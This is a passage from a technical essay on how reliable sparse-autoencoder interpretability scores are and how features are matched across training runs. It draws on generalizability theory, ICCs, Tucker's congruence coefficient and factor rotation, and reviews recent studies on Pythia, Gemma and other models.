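The draw term moves all features up or down together, as in the invented table. The feature×draw term is the part that happens to favour some features over others in a given draw, and it disturbs the ranking. If one averages over n_d draws and n_e explainers, the reliability of the ranking is

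G = σ²_f / (σ²_f + σ²_fd/n_d + σ²_fe/n_e + σ²_res/(n_d n_e))

where σ²_f is the variance between features, σ²_fd and σ²_fe belong to the two interactions, and σ²_res is the residual. A decision study puts different numbers of draws and explainers into this formula to find the best use of a budget. With invented components of 10 for features, 20 for feature×draw, 6 for feature×explainer and 10 for the residual, a single score has a reliability of 0.22. If the budget allows eight explanations per feature, the options are:

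| Draws | Explainers | Reliability |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1 | 0.51 |
| 4 | 2 | 0.52 |
| 2 | 4 | 0.44 |
| 1 | 8 | 0.31 |

Using eight explainers on one draw helps little, because the largest source of error stays at full size.

With a single facet, the formula reduces to the Spearman-Brown formula, and the number of measurements needed for a reliability of 0.80 is four times the noise variance divided by the variance between objects. Żatuchin (2026), in *The Dice Roll Method*, applies this rule to the number of brands that language models recommend when a researcher repeats a question. Across 250 different questions, five runs gave a reliability of 0.96. Across five versions of one question about gifts, five runs gave 0.27, with a confidence interval from 0 to 0.52. The data came from different studies, but range restriction predicts such a gap, since versions of one question should differ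 less than unrelated questions. An earlier version of the paper recommended fixed numbers of runs. Żatuchin withdrew those numbers after finding that they rested on synthetic data, and the current version recommends a pilot study instead.

A crossed design for features might use 200 features, three corpora, four draws from each corpus, two explainers and two wordings of each explanation. Scoring every feature under all 48 conditions would give 9,600 scores. The draws would be nested within corpora, because each draw comes from only one corpus. It would also make sense to redraw the explainer's texts separately from the scoring texts, since either could be the source of the noise.

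### How stable automatic interpretability scores are

Van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, studied these sources of error one at a time. Their subject was automatic interpretability, in which one language model describes a feature from texts that activate it and another model tests the description. They compared four scores:

- Simulation is the correlation between the activations that the scoring model predicts from the description and the real ones.
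- Detection measures how well the scoring model separates activating texts from random ones, with 0.5 for guessing.
- Fuzzing marks particular tokens in a text and tests whether the scoring model can tell correct marks from wrong ones, again with 0.5 for guessing.
- Purity measures whether the texts with the highest activations are the ones that fit the description.

The team scored roughly 160 to 270 features per experiment from an SAE on Pythia-160M, a small model, and another on Apertus-8B, a larger Swiss one. The corpora were the Pile (a large mixed collection on which both SAEs were trained), the web corpus C4, Wikipedia and GitHub code. For the draws, they took five random sets of ten texts from each feature's 100 most activating ones. They also compared two explainers, Gemini Flash and GPT-4o-mini, and scored each explanation together with three paraphrases. Gemini Flash did all the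 scoring. The ICCs are of the form ICC(1,1) for draws and ICC(2,1) for everything else:

| What changes | Model | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corpus | Pythia | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.08 | 0.12 |
| Corpus | Apertus | 0.16 | 0.41 | 0.02 | 0.11 |
| Draw | Pythia | −0.02 | 0.18 | 0.35 | −0.01 |
| Draw | Apertus | −0.05 | 0.07 | 0.16 | −0.08 |
| Explainer | Pythia | 0.57 | 0.75 | 0.30 | 0.48 |
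| Explainer | Apertus | 0.44 | 0.85 | 0.13 | 0.29 |
| Paraphrase | Pythia | 0.86 | 0.82 | 0.24 | 0.65 |
| Paraphrase | Apertus | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.27 | 0.85 |

Changing the scoring texts affects simulation and detection scores much more than rewording the explanation, which has little effect. One Pythia feature received almost the same explanation in all five draws, about algebraic equations and variable assignments, but its simulation score ranged from −0.18 to 0.73. Its detection score was 0.65 every time. Van der Ben and colleagues conclude that the scoring texts cause the noise and that similar explanations do not guarantee similar scores.

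They also checked whether the same features ranked in the top ten each time, by dividing the overlap between two top-ten lists by the overlap expected by chance. Across paraphrases, the ratio for detection was about 43 on both models, so the lists shared about nine of their ten features. Across draws, the ratio for simulation was 0.8 on Pythia and 1.0 on Apertus, no better than picking features at random. Fuzzing had the highest ratios across draws, 6.2 and 4.5, although it was the least stable score across paraphrases.

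Low agreement between corpora is harder to interpret, as van der Ben and colleagues acknowledge. A feature that responds to programming may deserve a different score on Wikipedia. They argue that this cannot be the whole explanation, because scores also disagree between the Pile and C4, which are both general text. But changing the corpus always changes the example texts too, so some of the disagreement must be the same kind of noise that appears between draws. Only a design with several draws from each corpus could separate that noise from the effect of the corpus itself. The choice of corpus also determines which features one can score. On Pythia, 258 features were active somewhere in the Pile sample, but only 190 were active in all four corpora.

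### Noise or narrow range

Since a low ICC can come from noise or from a lack of differences between features, it is worth checking which applies here. Van der Ben and colleagues publish the mean and standard deviation of the scores in each condition. Combining these with the ICCs gives rough estimates of the spread between features and of the noise, which are not in the paper itself. For Pythia they are:

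| Score | What changes | Spread between features (SD) | Noise (SD) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | Paraphrase | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| Detection | Explainer | 0.05 | 0.03 |
| Detection | Draw | 0.02 | 0.05 |
| Simulation | Paraphrase | 0.29 | 0.12 |
| Simulation | Draw | 0.09 | 0.25 |

For detection, the noise is about the same across draws as across paraphrases. The ICC is 0.18 across draws and 0.82 across paraphrases mainly because the features' scores differ less in the draw experiment. If those scores had a spread of 0.10 and the same noise, the ICC across draws would be about 0.8. A noise level of 0.05 is also small in absolute terms, since with ten activating and ten random texts, classifying a single text differently changes the score by 0.05.

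Range restriction is only part of the explanation. In the explainer experiment, detection scores had about the same overall spread as in the draw experiment but agreed much better. Both explainers worked from the same ten texts, so their errors were probably correlated, which makes reliability look too high. The shared texts are a hidden facet, the term in generalizability theory for a condition that never varies. The paraphrase ICCs have the same weakness, since all versions of an explanation were tested on the same texts.

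Noise is the main problem for simulation. Redrawing the texts produces noise with a standard deviation of about 0.25, nearly three times the spread between features.

The negative ICCs probably arise because something in how the draws were made or scored shifted all the features' scores together. The mean simulation score of a whole draw on Pythia ranged from −0.12 to 0.52, although with 239 features, chance alone should move such a mean by only about 0.02. The same draw had the highest mean on both models, and another had the lowest on both. ICC(1,1) assumes no such shifts. With the shifts removed, the estimated ICC(3,1) for simulation is about 0.12 on Pythia and 0.04 on Apertus. The rankings are therefore very unreliable, as the top-ten lists also indicate, but there is no sign that they agree less than chance across draws, which is how Van der Ben and colleagues interpret the negative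 ICCs.

In a small decision study based on the same numbers, detection would need about 19 draws per feature to rank Pythia features with a reliability of 0.80, and simulation would need about 30. With five draws, the reliability of detection would be 0.52.

### Comparing whole SAEs

Van der Ben and colleagues' main claim is about comparisons between SAE designs. They compared a BatchTopK SAE, a standard ReLU SAE and a Matryoshka SAE, which learns several nested dictionaries at once, and estimated how much each source contributes to the variance of the scores. The table gives percentages for Pythia and then Apertus:

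| Score | Corpus | Draw | Explainer | Paraphrase | SAE design |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | 38 / 39 | 50 / 47 | 5 / 5 | 4 / 5 | 2 / 3 |
| Detection | 60 / 46 | 20 / 17 | 11 / 9 | 8 / 13 | 1 / 15 |
| Fuzzing | 48 / 29 | 11 / 8 | 11 / 6 | 29 / 57 | 0 / 0 |
| Purity | 24 / 23 | 63 / 62 | 7 / 9 | 7 / 5 | 0 / 1 |

The shares add up to about 100 per cent without a term for differences between features, so they show how the five sources compare, not how much of the total variation each explains. They also depend on which levels the team chose. A set of corpora ranging from web text to code will produce more variance than four similar ones.

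SAEs are usually compared by averaging scores over many features, which largely cancels the noise of single features but not shifts that affect all of them. On Pythia, the three designs had mean simulation scores between 0.60 and 0.76, a much narrower range than that of the five draws. For detection, the designs differed by 0.02, as did the draws. The largest share of the variation for SAE design, 15 per cent for detection on Apertus, reflects a mean of 0.70 for BatchTopK and 0.62 for the other two designs. But in the explainer experiment, where Gemini Flash was again the explainer, the same BatchTopK SAE averaged only 0.62. This supports the paper's warning that a difference in the evaluation can be mistaken for a difference between SAEs.

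However, small differences between designs do not prove that they are equally good. The usual measure of effect size divides the difference between two means by the standard deviation of the scores, which noise inflates. *Clarifying the reliability paradox* (2025) makes this point about comparisons between groups of people. With a reliability of 0.25, the measured effect size is half the true one.

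In Chanin's audit of SAEBench, the object of measurement is the SAE. The automatic interpretability score is an average over 1,000 features, and its standard deviation was only 0.004 when Chanin repeated the evaluation on one SAE with new seeds. The scores of single features could still be very unstable, because independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.05 in each feature's score would add noise of only about 0.0016 to the average. Using the same 1,000 features in each run reduced the standard deviation to 0.002 on that SAE, so part of the noise came from sampling the features. On three other SAEs the reduction was smaller or absent.

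Testing on more datasets also makes scores more reliable. The original sparse probing test, which classifies texts from a few features, uses five datasets, and a newer version called sae-probes uses 113. When the classifier could use only one feature, the standard deviation across evaluation seeds was 0.009 for the original and 0.001 for sae-probes. The newer version also fits its classifiers differently, so the extra datasets may not account for all of the reduction.

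Repeating an evaluation cannot show how much the result depends on the SAE's training seed. To measure this, Chanin scored the four close variants of one design at nine points during training. On single-feature sparse probing, the variant accounted for 5 per cent of the variance, the training seed for 71 per cent and the point in training for 24 per cent. These shares are not ICCs, because they do not subtract the noise that remains in each variant's average. With three seeds per variant, we would expect seed noise alone to give the variants a share of about 71/3 = 24 per cent, so the observed 5 per cent is no evidence that they differ on this test. On seven of the 34 metrics, the variant accounted for more than 20 per cent of the variance, a level that pure noise almost never reached in simulations. Four of the seven measured basic properties such as reconstruction error.

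Range restriction probably matters here too. The average rank correlation between metrics was moderate (0.44) for four very different SAEs but only 0.08 for the four close variants. A benchmark that can distinguish two designs may still be useless for tuning one of them.

### Cut-offs

Van der Ben and colleagues recommend a stability check before interpreting these scores. One of its two conditions for passing is an ICC of at least 0.5, a threshold from a 2016 guideline by Terry Koo and Mae Li. *Literature review of stroke assessment for upper-extremity physical function* summarises the guideline as rating values below 0.5 poor, 0.5 to 0.75 moderate, 0.75 to 0.9 good and anything higher excellent. Other papers use different cutoffs. *SUST Bangla Emotional Speech Corpus (SUBESCO)* credits Koo and Li with a scale on which 0.40 to 0.59 is fair and 0.75 is already excellent, and *A systematic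 review of recommendations on screening strategies for breast cancer* counts 0.41 to 0.60 as moderate, so an ICC of 0.45 is poor, fair or moderate depending on the scale.

No scale of this kind can account for range restriction. The same scoring procedure could fail the check on a set of uniformly good features and pass it on a mixture of good and bad ones. The required level also depends on the use. An ICC of 0.2 may be enough for an average over 1,000 features, as long as no shift affects them all, but it is far too low for choosing one feature to study in detail.

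### The same object in every column

All of these coefficients assume that each row of the table follows one object across the columns. That holds when a researcher scores one SAE several times, because feature 2208 is the same feature in every draw. It also holds for Chanin's variants, where each row is a training recipe and each column is a seed. It does not hold for the features of two separately trained SAEs, because feature 2208 in one has no connection with feature 2208 in the other. An ICC computed from their scores would be meaningless, so Van der Ben and colleagues could compare their three designs only by their overall score distributions. An ICC for features across training runs first needs a rule for matching features between runs, and any matching errors would count as unreliability of the features.

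## Deciding whether two training runs found the same feature

Factor analysts have compared factors between studies since the 1940s. An analyst who finds five factors in one sample and five in another has to decide which to pair, and whether the factors in each pair are similar enough to count as the same. Researchers who compare two SAEs face the same two decisions, with thousands of features instead of five factors.

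### Tucker's congruence coefficient

The best-known measure of similarity between factors is Tucker's congruence coefficient. If xᵢ and yᵢ are the loadings of test i on the two factors, it is

φ = Σ xᵢyᵢ / √(Σ xᵢ² × Σ yᵢ²)

Tucker's congruence coefficient is the cosine similarity of two columns of factor loadings, the same formula that SAE researchers apply to decoder directions. Cyril Burt introduced it in 1948 and Ledyard Tucker's 1951 work made it popular, according to *A Modified Tucker's Congruence Coefficient for Factor Matching* (Lovik, Nassiri and colleagues, 2020).

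Like Pearson correlation, the congruence coefficient ignores the overall size of the loadings, but it does not subtract their means. In the invented example of five school tests, the verbal and quantitative columns of loadings have a Pearson correlation of −0.96, since tests that load highly on one factor load weakly on the other. Their congruence is +0.50, because every loading is positive. Lovik and colleagues cite a more extreme case, a column of positive loadings whose congruence with a reshuffled copy of itself never falls below 0.67.

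Their own modification is meant for questionnaires in which some items have reversed wording. It takes the absolute value of each product xᵢyᵢ before summing, so that a reversed item still counts towards the match. This would not work for SAEs, because unrelated features would look fairly similar. For two random directions in a space with hundreds of dimensions, about half the products are negative, so they nearly cancel and the sum is close to zero. With absolute values, the sum is about 2/π, or 0.64.

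### Cut-offs for factors and for features

In 2006 Urbano Lorenzo-Seva and Jos ten Berge compared congruence coefficients with the judgments of people who use factor analysis. They concluded that values from 0.85 to 0.94 indicate fair similarity and that factors with values above 0.95 can count as equal. SAE researchers often use a threshold of 0.7 to decide whether two training runs found the same feature.

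| Cosine | Angle | Squared length in common | Typical use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 18° | 90% | Two factors count as equal |
| 0.85 | 32° | 72% | Two factors are fairly similar |
| 0.70 | 46° | 49% | Two SAE features count as shared |

The third column gives the square of the cosine, which is the share of one vector's squared length that lies along the other. At a cosine of 0.7, slightly more than half of each vector's squared length is perpendicular to the other vector. A cut-off of 0.7 is lenient by psychologists' standards.

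The same cosine is stronger evidence of a match in a space with more dimensions. The cosine between two random directions in d dimensions averages 0, with a standard deviation of about 1/√d. That is 0.18 for a questionnaire with 30 items and 0.036 for an activation space with 768 dimensions. A cosine of 0.7 is therefore about 4 standard deviations above chance in the first case and 19 in the second. Factor loadings also tend to be positive, which raises the congruence of unrelated factors, as in the school tests. Decoder directions have no such general tendency.

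The psychologists' cut-offs also depend on the judgment of experts, who can read two lists of loadings on named test items and decide whether the factors mean the same thing. Nobody can read an SAE feature's 768 activation coordinates this way, so the nearest equivalent is to compare explanations of the features. Song and colleagues had a language model rate the similarity of automatic explanations for matched features. Pairs with cosines above 0.58 averaged 8.3 out of 10, and pairs between 0.34 and 0.58 averaged 4.1. This supports a cut-off somewhere in the upper range, but the top group is too broad to show whether 0.7 is better than 0.6 or 0.85.

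Fixed congruence cut-offs have limits even in psychology. Lovik and colleagues drew 1,000 overlapping samples from a Belgian personality survey and looked for the same five factors in each. Some matching factors had a congruence as low as 0.47, and no single cut-off worked in every case.

### Ways of choosing partners

Matching is necessary because the order of factors can change between samples. In the same survey, 449 of the 1,000 samples gave the factors in a different order from the first sample. The order of features in an SAE is even less informative, since shuffling the rows of the encoder and the columns of the decoder in the same way gives an SAE that behaves identically.

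The simplest procedure pairs each feature in run A with the feature in run B that has the highest cosine. The average of these maxima is the mean maximum cosine similarity. Several features in A can share a partner in B, so the score can be high even if B contains only part of what A contains. The alternative is one-to-one assignment. The Hungarian algorithm, which Harold Kuhn published in 1955, finds the pairing with the highest total similarity. Suppose that the cosines are as follows:

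| | B₁ | B₂ |
|---|---|---|
| A₁ | 0.95 | 0.60 |
| A₂ | 0.80 | 0.10 |

The nearest-neighbour rule matches both A₁ and A₂ to B₁, for an average similarity of 0.88. That average does not show that B₂ was left out. The Hungarian algorithm maximises total similarity, so it pairs A₁ with B₂ and A₂ with B₁ (0.60 + 0.80 = 1.40) rather than A₁ with B₁ and A₂ with B₂ (0.95 + 0.10 = 1.05). This separates A₁ from the nearly identical B₁, and a researcher using a cut-off of 0.7 would conclude that A₁ had failed to reappear.

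Paulo and Belrose found that most features had the same cosine under both rules, and that the choice of rule hardly changed the share of features found in both runs. The running time of one-to-one assignment grows with the cube of the number of features. According to an earlier blog post on their work by the research group EleutherAI, matching 131,000 features this way takes eight hours and more than 300 gigabytes of memory.

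Each feature has an encoder direction and a decoder direction, and one could compare features by either. Paulo and Belrose compute a Hungarian matching from each, and count a feature as shared only if it has the same partner in both matchings and both cosine similarities are at least 0.7.

The choice of rule can greatly change how many features count as shared. Jedryszek and Crook (2026), in *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization*, applied several rules to the same SAEs, trained on images of handwritten digits with three seeds. In one standard setup, 48 per cent of features had a decoder cosine above 0.7 with their nearest neighbour, but only 1.7 per cent met Paulo and Belrose's rule. The gap must come from differences between the encoders, from several features having the same nearest neighbour, or from both.

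Percentages also depend on which features one counts. Jedryszek and Crook added a penalty on large weights to TopK SAEs for the language model Pythia-70M. Among working features, the share that met the strict rule rose from less than 2 per cent to about 35 per cent. But at the sparsest setting the penalty left only 1,699 of 16,384 features working, and the number of shared features rose from at most 330 to roughly 600.

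### What an average can hide

Song and colleagues propose a single score for the agreement between two dictionaries, the pairwise dictionary mean correlation coefficient (PW-MCC). For two dictionaries of n features with directions aᵢ and bⱼ, it is

PW-MCC = (1/n) × max over π of Σᵢ |aᵢ · b_π(i)| / (‖aᵢ‖ ‖b_π(i)‖)

where π is a one-to-one pairing that gives feature i the partner π(i). The Hungarian algorithm finds the best π. With more than two runs, one averages the score over all pairs of runs. Despite the name, the quantity inside the sum is a cosine and not a correlation.

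The absolute value makes a direction and its opposite count as a perfect match. This suits factors because an analyst can reverse a factor and its scores together without changing the model. In most SAEs, though, activations cannot be negative, so a feature that points the opposite way cannot replace the original. Taking the absolute value probably has little effect on the average for real dictionaries, but it could matter for individual pairs.

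A more serious limitation is that very different situations can give the same mean. Suppose that in one pair of runs, 65 per cent of the features have a cosine of 0.98 with their partners and the other 35 per cent have 0.15, so most features reappeared almost exactly and the rest did not reappear. In a second pair, every feature has a cosine of 0.69, so all of them reappeared only approximately and none would pass a cut-off of 0.7. PW-MCC is 0.69 for both pairs.

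Paulo and Belrose's data look more like the first case, with a group of close matches and a group of largely unrelated pairs. In the first version of their paper, the average similarity was 0.72 for features whose encoder and decoder matchings agreed on a partner and 0.33 for the others. A histogram of the cosines would show such a split, and would make the PW-MCC of about 0.80 that Song and colleagues report for TopK SAEs easier to interpret.

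### Nine runs on Pythia-160M

In their main experiment, Paulo and Belrose trained TopK SAEs with 32,768 features on one layer of Pythia-160M, using the same 8 billion tokens from the Pile in the same order for every seed. Under the strict rule, two runs shared 42 per cent of their features. The EleutherAI post gave 53 per cent for SAEs of the same size on the same layer, so the same team's estimates for this setup differ by 11 percentage points.

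The post also justifies its cut-off of 0.7, which excludes more than 99 per cent of the features whose encoder and decoder matchings disagree. This is a better reason than convention, but it comes from one set of SAEs. Where many cosines lie in the middle range, the percentage of shared features will depend more on the exact cut-off.

Paulo and Belrose then trained seven more SAEs and compared all 36 pairs. About 35 per cent of the features in a typical run had no counterpart in any of the other eight. If every feature had the same 42 per cent chance of appearing in each new run, independently of the other runs, only about 1 per cent would be missing from all eight (0.58⁸ = 0.013). So features must differ greatly in how likely they are to reappear. Gerasimov and colleagues estimate this likelihood for each feature. The share of unmatched features fell slowly as Paulo and Belrose added runs,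 and a curve that levels off above zero fitted the decline better than one that reaches zero. This suggests that collecting features from more and more runs would not produce a complete list.

Many features that appeared in only one run still had good explanations in Paulo and Belrose's tests, although features that reappeared in more runs had higher automatic interpretability scores on average. For example, one single-run feature was active on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. Its assigned partner in the other run, with a similarity of 0.10, was active on single characters inside longer words. In a pair with a similarity of 0.97, both features were active on adverbs such as "often" and "sometimes". These examples exaggerate the contrast somewhat, because Paulo and Belrose chose poorly matched pairs in which one feature had a good explanation and the other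 had a bad one.

They also varied the training setup:

- SAEs with more features shared a smaller proportion of them. The SAEs for Llama 3 8B, which shared only 30 per cent, had four times as many features as those for Pythia-160M.
- Allowing more active features per token (a larger k) reduced the overlap.
- Longer training increased it.
- On GPT-2, ReLU and Gated SAEs trained with an L1 penalty had more overlap than TopK SAEs, even at similar sparsity.

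Earlier studies found more than 90 per cent of features shared between seeds on GPT-2. Their SAEs were smaller and used ReLU, and both differences should raise the overlap. But the effect of ReLU is uncertain, since Song and colleagues found the highest agreement with TopK and BatchTopK. They used a different layer and measure, and compared the designs at the settings that gave each the most agreement.

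Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE usefully divides up activation space but does not give a complete list of the features a model uses. Their evidence is strong for individual directions in TopK SAEs of this kind, but it leaves open whether the unmatched features in one run span the same subspace as those in the other.

### Runs that share a seed

Runs that start from the same weights are not independent repeats. Gemma Scope is a public collection of SAEs that Google DeepMind trained on its Gemma 2 models. Members of the DeepMind team told Paulo and Belrose that every SAE in the collection started from the same random seed. This weakens earlier work that used the Hungarian algorithm to match Gemma Scope features between neighbouring layers. If feature 500 starts in the same direction in every SAE, some of the similarity after training may be left over from the start.

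The similarity left over from shared starting weights could be large. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes SAEs whose decoder directions start at random and must keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with their starting values. These SAEs were competitive with fully trained ones on four standard metrics. Suppose two SAEs start from the same weights, and each direction moves until its cosine with its starting value is 0.8. If the two movements are unrelated, the final directions still have a cosine of 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, which is close to the usual cut-off for a match even though the SAEs have learned nothing in common.

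Feature numbers offer a simple check on whether two runs were independent. In independent runs with 65,000 features each, a matched pair has about a 1 in 65,000 chance of sharing a number. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compares SAEs trained on small amounts of data with references trained on 500 million tokens. It includes three example pairs from SAEs with 65,000 features. In two of the pairs, both features have the same number (2782 in one pair and 1507 in the other), which suggests that the SAEs started from the same weights. The two features numbered 2782 have a similarity below 0.2 and different explanations, so their match may reflect little more than the shared starting point.

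### How well unrelated dictionaries match

A cosine between two random directions in a large space is usually close to zero, but a matching procedure does not pick pairs at random. It searches thousands of candidates for the best one. The largest of n draws from a normal distribution lies roughly √(2 ln n) standard deviations above the mean, and the standard deviation of a random cosine is 1/√d, so the best match among n random directions has a cosine of roughly

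√(2 ln n / d)

For n = 16,384 and d = 768, the formula gives 4.4 × 0.036 = 0.16, slightly above the actual average of about 0.14. Two dictionaries of pure noise would therefore appear to agree a little. They would appear to agree more in a smaller space. With the same number of features in 128 dimensions, the formula gives 0.39.

The psychologists Korth and Tucker (1975), in *The Distribution of Chance Congruence Coefficients from Simulated Data*, used simulation to find how large congruence coefficients get when factor patterns match only by chance. For SAEs, the corresponding baseline is a pair of random dictionaries. *PhysSAE* (2026), a study of networks that solve physics equations, applies the same Hungarian matching to two random dictionaries of the same size as the real ones.

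Some baselines are easy to beat. *Temporal Island Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Clinical Time-Series Models* (2026) reports an average decoder cosine of 0.724 for matched features in models of hospital data, compared with 0.034 for a baseline that draws the candidates at random. But the procedure selected the candidates for the real matches because their decoder directions were similar, and even two random dictionaries would score above 0.034 with candidates selected that way. The agreement may well be real, but the comparison exaggerates it.

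Random directions spread evenly over the whole space are a lenient baseline because trained features follow the directions in which activations vary. Activations may vary mainly in a small part of the space. If the features of both SAEs were confined to 100 of the 768 dimensions, the formula would give 0.44 instead of 0.16. A stricter baseline would draw random directions with the same pattern of variation as the activations.

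A match can be better than chance and still be poor. Lovik and colleagues note that significance tests for congruence often give positive results for values below 0.80, even for factors known to differ. The gap between a better-than-chance match and a good one is even wider for SAEs. In Paulo and Belrose's table of examples, one pair has a similarity of 0.44, which is far above chance, but one feature is active on abbreviations in legal citations and the other on punctuation marks.

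### Agreement arrives later than reconstruction

Researchers often judge whether an SAE has finished training by its reconstruction error. Two studies that used random baselines found this misleading. In *Timescale Separation in Sparse Dictionary Learning*, Liu trained SAEs on the 128-dimensional activations of a small transformer for arithmetic modulo 113. Reconstruction stopped improving by epoch 20 (an epoch is one pass through the training data), but the mean maximum cosine similarity between TopK SAEs with different seeds kept rising for more than 1,000 epochs. It levelled off at 0.73, 2.44 times the value for random dictionaries.

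*Null-Calibrated Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoder Decoder Reproducibility* reports a more extreme gap. In runs with little computing power and a stored set of activations, reconstruction could appear to have converged while the similarity between decoders was still within 1.5 per cent of the random baseline. A researcher who compared seeds at that point would conclude that the features were arbitrary, although longer training raised the agreement. The study also treats comparisons between seeds as dependent. Nine runs, as in Paulo and Belrose's experiment, give 36 pairs, but each run appears in eight of them, so the pairs contain much less information than 36 independent comparisons would.

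Liu also tested Pythia models. On one layer of Pythia-410M, SAEs of very different widths all reached 4.3 to 4.7 times the random baseline when trained for long enough, and an apparent limit on how wide an SAE could be before its features became unstable disappeared. Some of the effect of width in Paulo and Belrose's results might therefore come from wider SAEs needing more training.

Multiples of chance are hard to compare between models. In the arithmetic model the baseline was 0.73/2.44 = 0.30, so even perfect agreement would be only 3.3 times chance. Pythia-410M has 1,024 dimensions, so with 1,000 to 10,000 features its baseline would be about 0.10 to 0.12, and 4.3 to 4.7 times that is a cosine of only 0.4 to 0.6. The model with the larger multiple therefore probably has the weaker agreement. Cohen's kappa, which psychologists use to measure agreement between raters, instead corrects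 for chance by dividing the improvement over chance by the largest improvement possible. The same correction gives (0.73 − 0.30)/(1 − 0.30) = 0.61 for the arithmetic model and roughly 0.35 to 0.5 for Pythia-410M.

Ghosh and colleagues found a similar lag when they varied the amount of training data. They compared each SAE for Gemma 2 2B with a reference SAE trained on 500 million tokens. Reconstruction was only modestly worse with 5 million tokens and very close to the reference with 25 or 50 million. The features took longer:

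| SAE | Training tokens | Encoder and decoder agree on the partner | Both cosines also exceed 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BatchTopK, 16,000 features | 5 million | 67% | 2% |
| | 25 million | 80% | 17% |
| | 50 million | 83% | 29% |
| ReLU, 65,000 features | 5 million | 76% | 28% |
| | 25 million | 83% | 41% |
| | 50 million | 85% | 47% |

Ghosh and colleagues interpret the third column as a sign that SAEs learn recognisable counterparts before they learn the exact directions. If the runs did start from the same weights, that would also affect this column the most. The last column is harder to explain that way, since it rises steadily with more data, but it also depends on the cut-off. With 5 million tokens, the matched decoder directions of the BatchTopK SAE had an average cosine of 0.45, well above chance, and a lower cut-off might have counted many more of them as shared.

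Agreement between runs can also be high early in training and then fall. SAE training often includes resampling, which replaces features that have stopped being active. In Liu's experiment, resampling raised the similarity between seeds to 0.888 at epoch 10, but the similarity later fell below that of SAEs trained without resampling. The early rise may have occurred because resampling gave both runs new features based on the same poorly reconstructed inputs. Measuring similarity only at epoch 10 would have wrongly suggested that resampling makes features stable across seeds.

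### Directions and activations

Two features with the same direction can be active on different tokens, because what a feature responds to depends partly on the other features in the dictionary. In the toy SAE, which has directions d₁ = (1, 0), d₂ = (0, 1) and d₃ = (0.6, 0.8) and allows only one active feature at a time, the vector (1.2, 1.7) activated d₃. A second SAE with d₁ and d₂ but not d₃ would represent the same vector with d₂. The d₂ directions in the two SAEs have a cosine of 1, but only the second SAE's d₂ is active on this input.

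Features can be compared directly by running both SAEs on the same inputs and correlating the activations of matched features. In *Beyond SAEs*, Choi, Lim and colleagues (2026) compared both activations and decoder directions for two image models and two language models, with three seeds each. They call the correlation of activations MCC, which is easy to confuse with Song and colleagues' PW-MCC, a comparison of directions.

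Consistent directions did not always come with consistent activations. MP-SAE had some of the most consistent directions but much less consistent activations, while ReLU and TopK SAEs did better on activations and worse on directions. Choi and colleagues got the same ranking of methods when they matched features by their activations instead of their directions. *Null-Calibrated Evaluation* also found that agreement between activations lagged behind agreement between decoders as training continued. It recommends reporting both, together with reconstruction and a test against known features or a practical task.

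Duplicate features can inflate the measured agreement between two runs. If both dictionaries contain many near-copies of a few directions, each copy has a close match in the other dictionary and counts as a separate success. Choi and colleagues saw this when they tested versions of their method on the image model CLIP. One version had 5,564 duplicates among about 12,000 features and an average cosine of 0.85 between seeds. Adding a penalty for similar features reduced the duplicates to one and the average cosine to 0.78.

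Whether it matters more that two features have similar directions or that they are active on the same inputs depends on what a researcher wants to do with them. Steering adds a feature's direction to a model's activations to change its output, so two features with nearly the same direction should have nearly the same effect. A monitor that flags harmful requests depends on when the feature is active, so two features that flagged different requests would not be interchangeable, even if their decoder directions had a cosine similarity of 0.95.

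## Why factor loadings can be rotated without changing the fit

Matching factors or features between runs makes sense only if each one is well defined. In factor analysis, it is doubtful that factors are well defined even within a single study, because the correlations do not determine the axes and the analyst has to choose them.

### The algebra of rotation

Take the common factor model with uncorrelated factors, so that the implied correlation matrix is Σ = ΛΛᵀ + Ψ. A square matrix Q is orthogonal if QQᵀ = I, where I is the identity matrix. Multiplying by Q turns or reflects a set of axes without changing any length or angle. Since QQᵀ = I, one can insert it into the model at no cost:

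x = Λξ + ε = (ΛQ)(Qᵀξ) + ε

The analyst can now treat ΛQ as the loadings and Qᵀξ as the factor scores. The new factors are still uncorrelated and still have a variance of 1, and the implied correlations are the same as before:

(ΛQ)(ΛQ)ᵀ + Ψ = ΛQQᵀΛᵀ + Ψ = ΛΛᵀ + Ψ

For m factors, Q has m² entries, and the condition QQᵀ = I imposes m(m + 1)/2 separate equations. That leaves m(m − 1)/2 free angles, or one for two factors and ten for five. With a single factor, the analyst can only reverse its sign.

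Psychologists call this freedom rotational indeterminacy. Collecting more data does not reduce it, because it remains even when the correlations are known exactly. As Rohe and Zeng recount, Anderson and Rubin showed in 1956 that all rotations fit equally well if the factors follow a normal distribution. (Non-normal factors can leave traces in the data beyond the correlations, and these can remove the freedom.)

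### Two abilities, or one ability and a leaning

Suppose that four tests each have a unique variance of 0.36. The table gives two sets of loadings for them:

| Test | Verbal | Quantitative | General | Contrast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | 0.8 | 0 | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| Reading | 0.8 | 0 | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| Arithmetic | 0 | 0.8 | 0.57 | −0.57 |
| Geometry | 0 | 0.8 | 0.57 | −0.57 |

The second pair of factors is the first pair rotated by 45°, with one axis reversed so that the verbal tests have positive loadings on both. Each new loading has a size of exactly 0.8/√2, or about 0.566.

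Under the first solution, vocabulary and reading correlate at 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. Under the second, they also correlate at 0.566² + 0.566² = 0.32 + 0.32 = 0.64. Vocabulary and arithmetic correlate at 0 under the first solution and at 0.32 − 0.32 = 0 under the second. The two solutions also give the same correlation for every other pair of tests, so they fit any set of observed correlations equally well.

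However, the first solution suggests that students have two unrelated abilities, while the second suggests that they have an overall level of ability and a leaning towards words or numbers. A student with a verbal score of 1.5 and a quantitative score of −0.5 has a general score of (1.5 − 0.5)/√2 = 0.71 and a contrast score of (1.5 + 0.5)/√2 = 1.41. Both solutions predict 1.2 on the verbal tests and −0.4 on the two quantitative tests.

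Several things stay the same under any rotation:

- the fit, since every implied correlation is unchanged
- each test's communality, the share of its variance that the factors explain together (here 0.64)
- the subspace that the columns of loadings span
- the part of each student's test scores that the factors predict.

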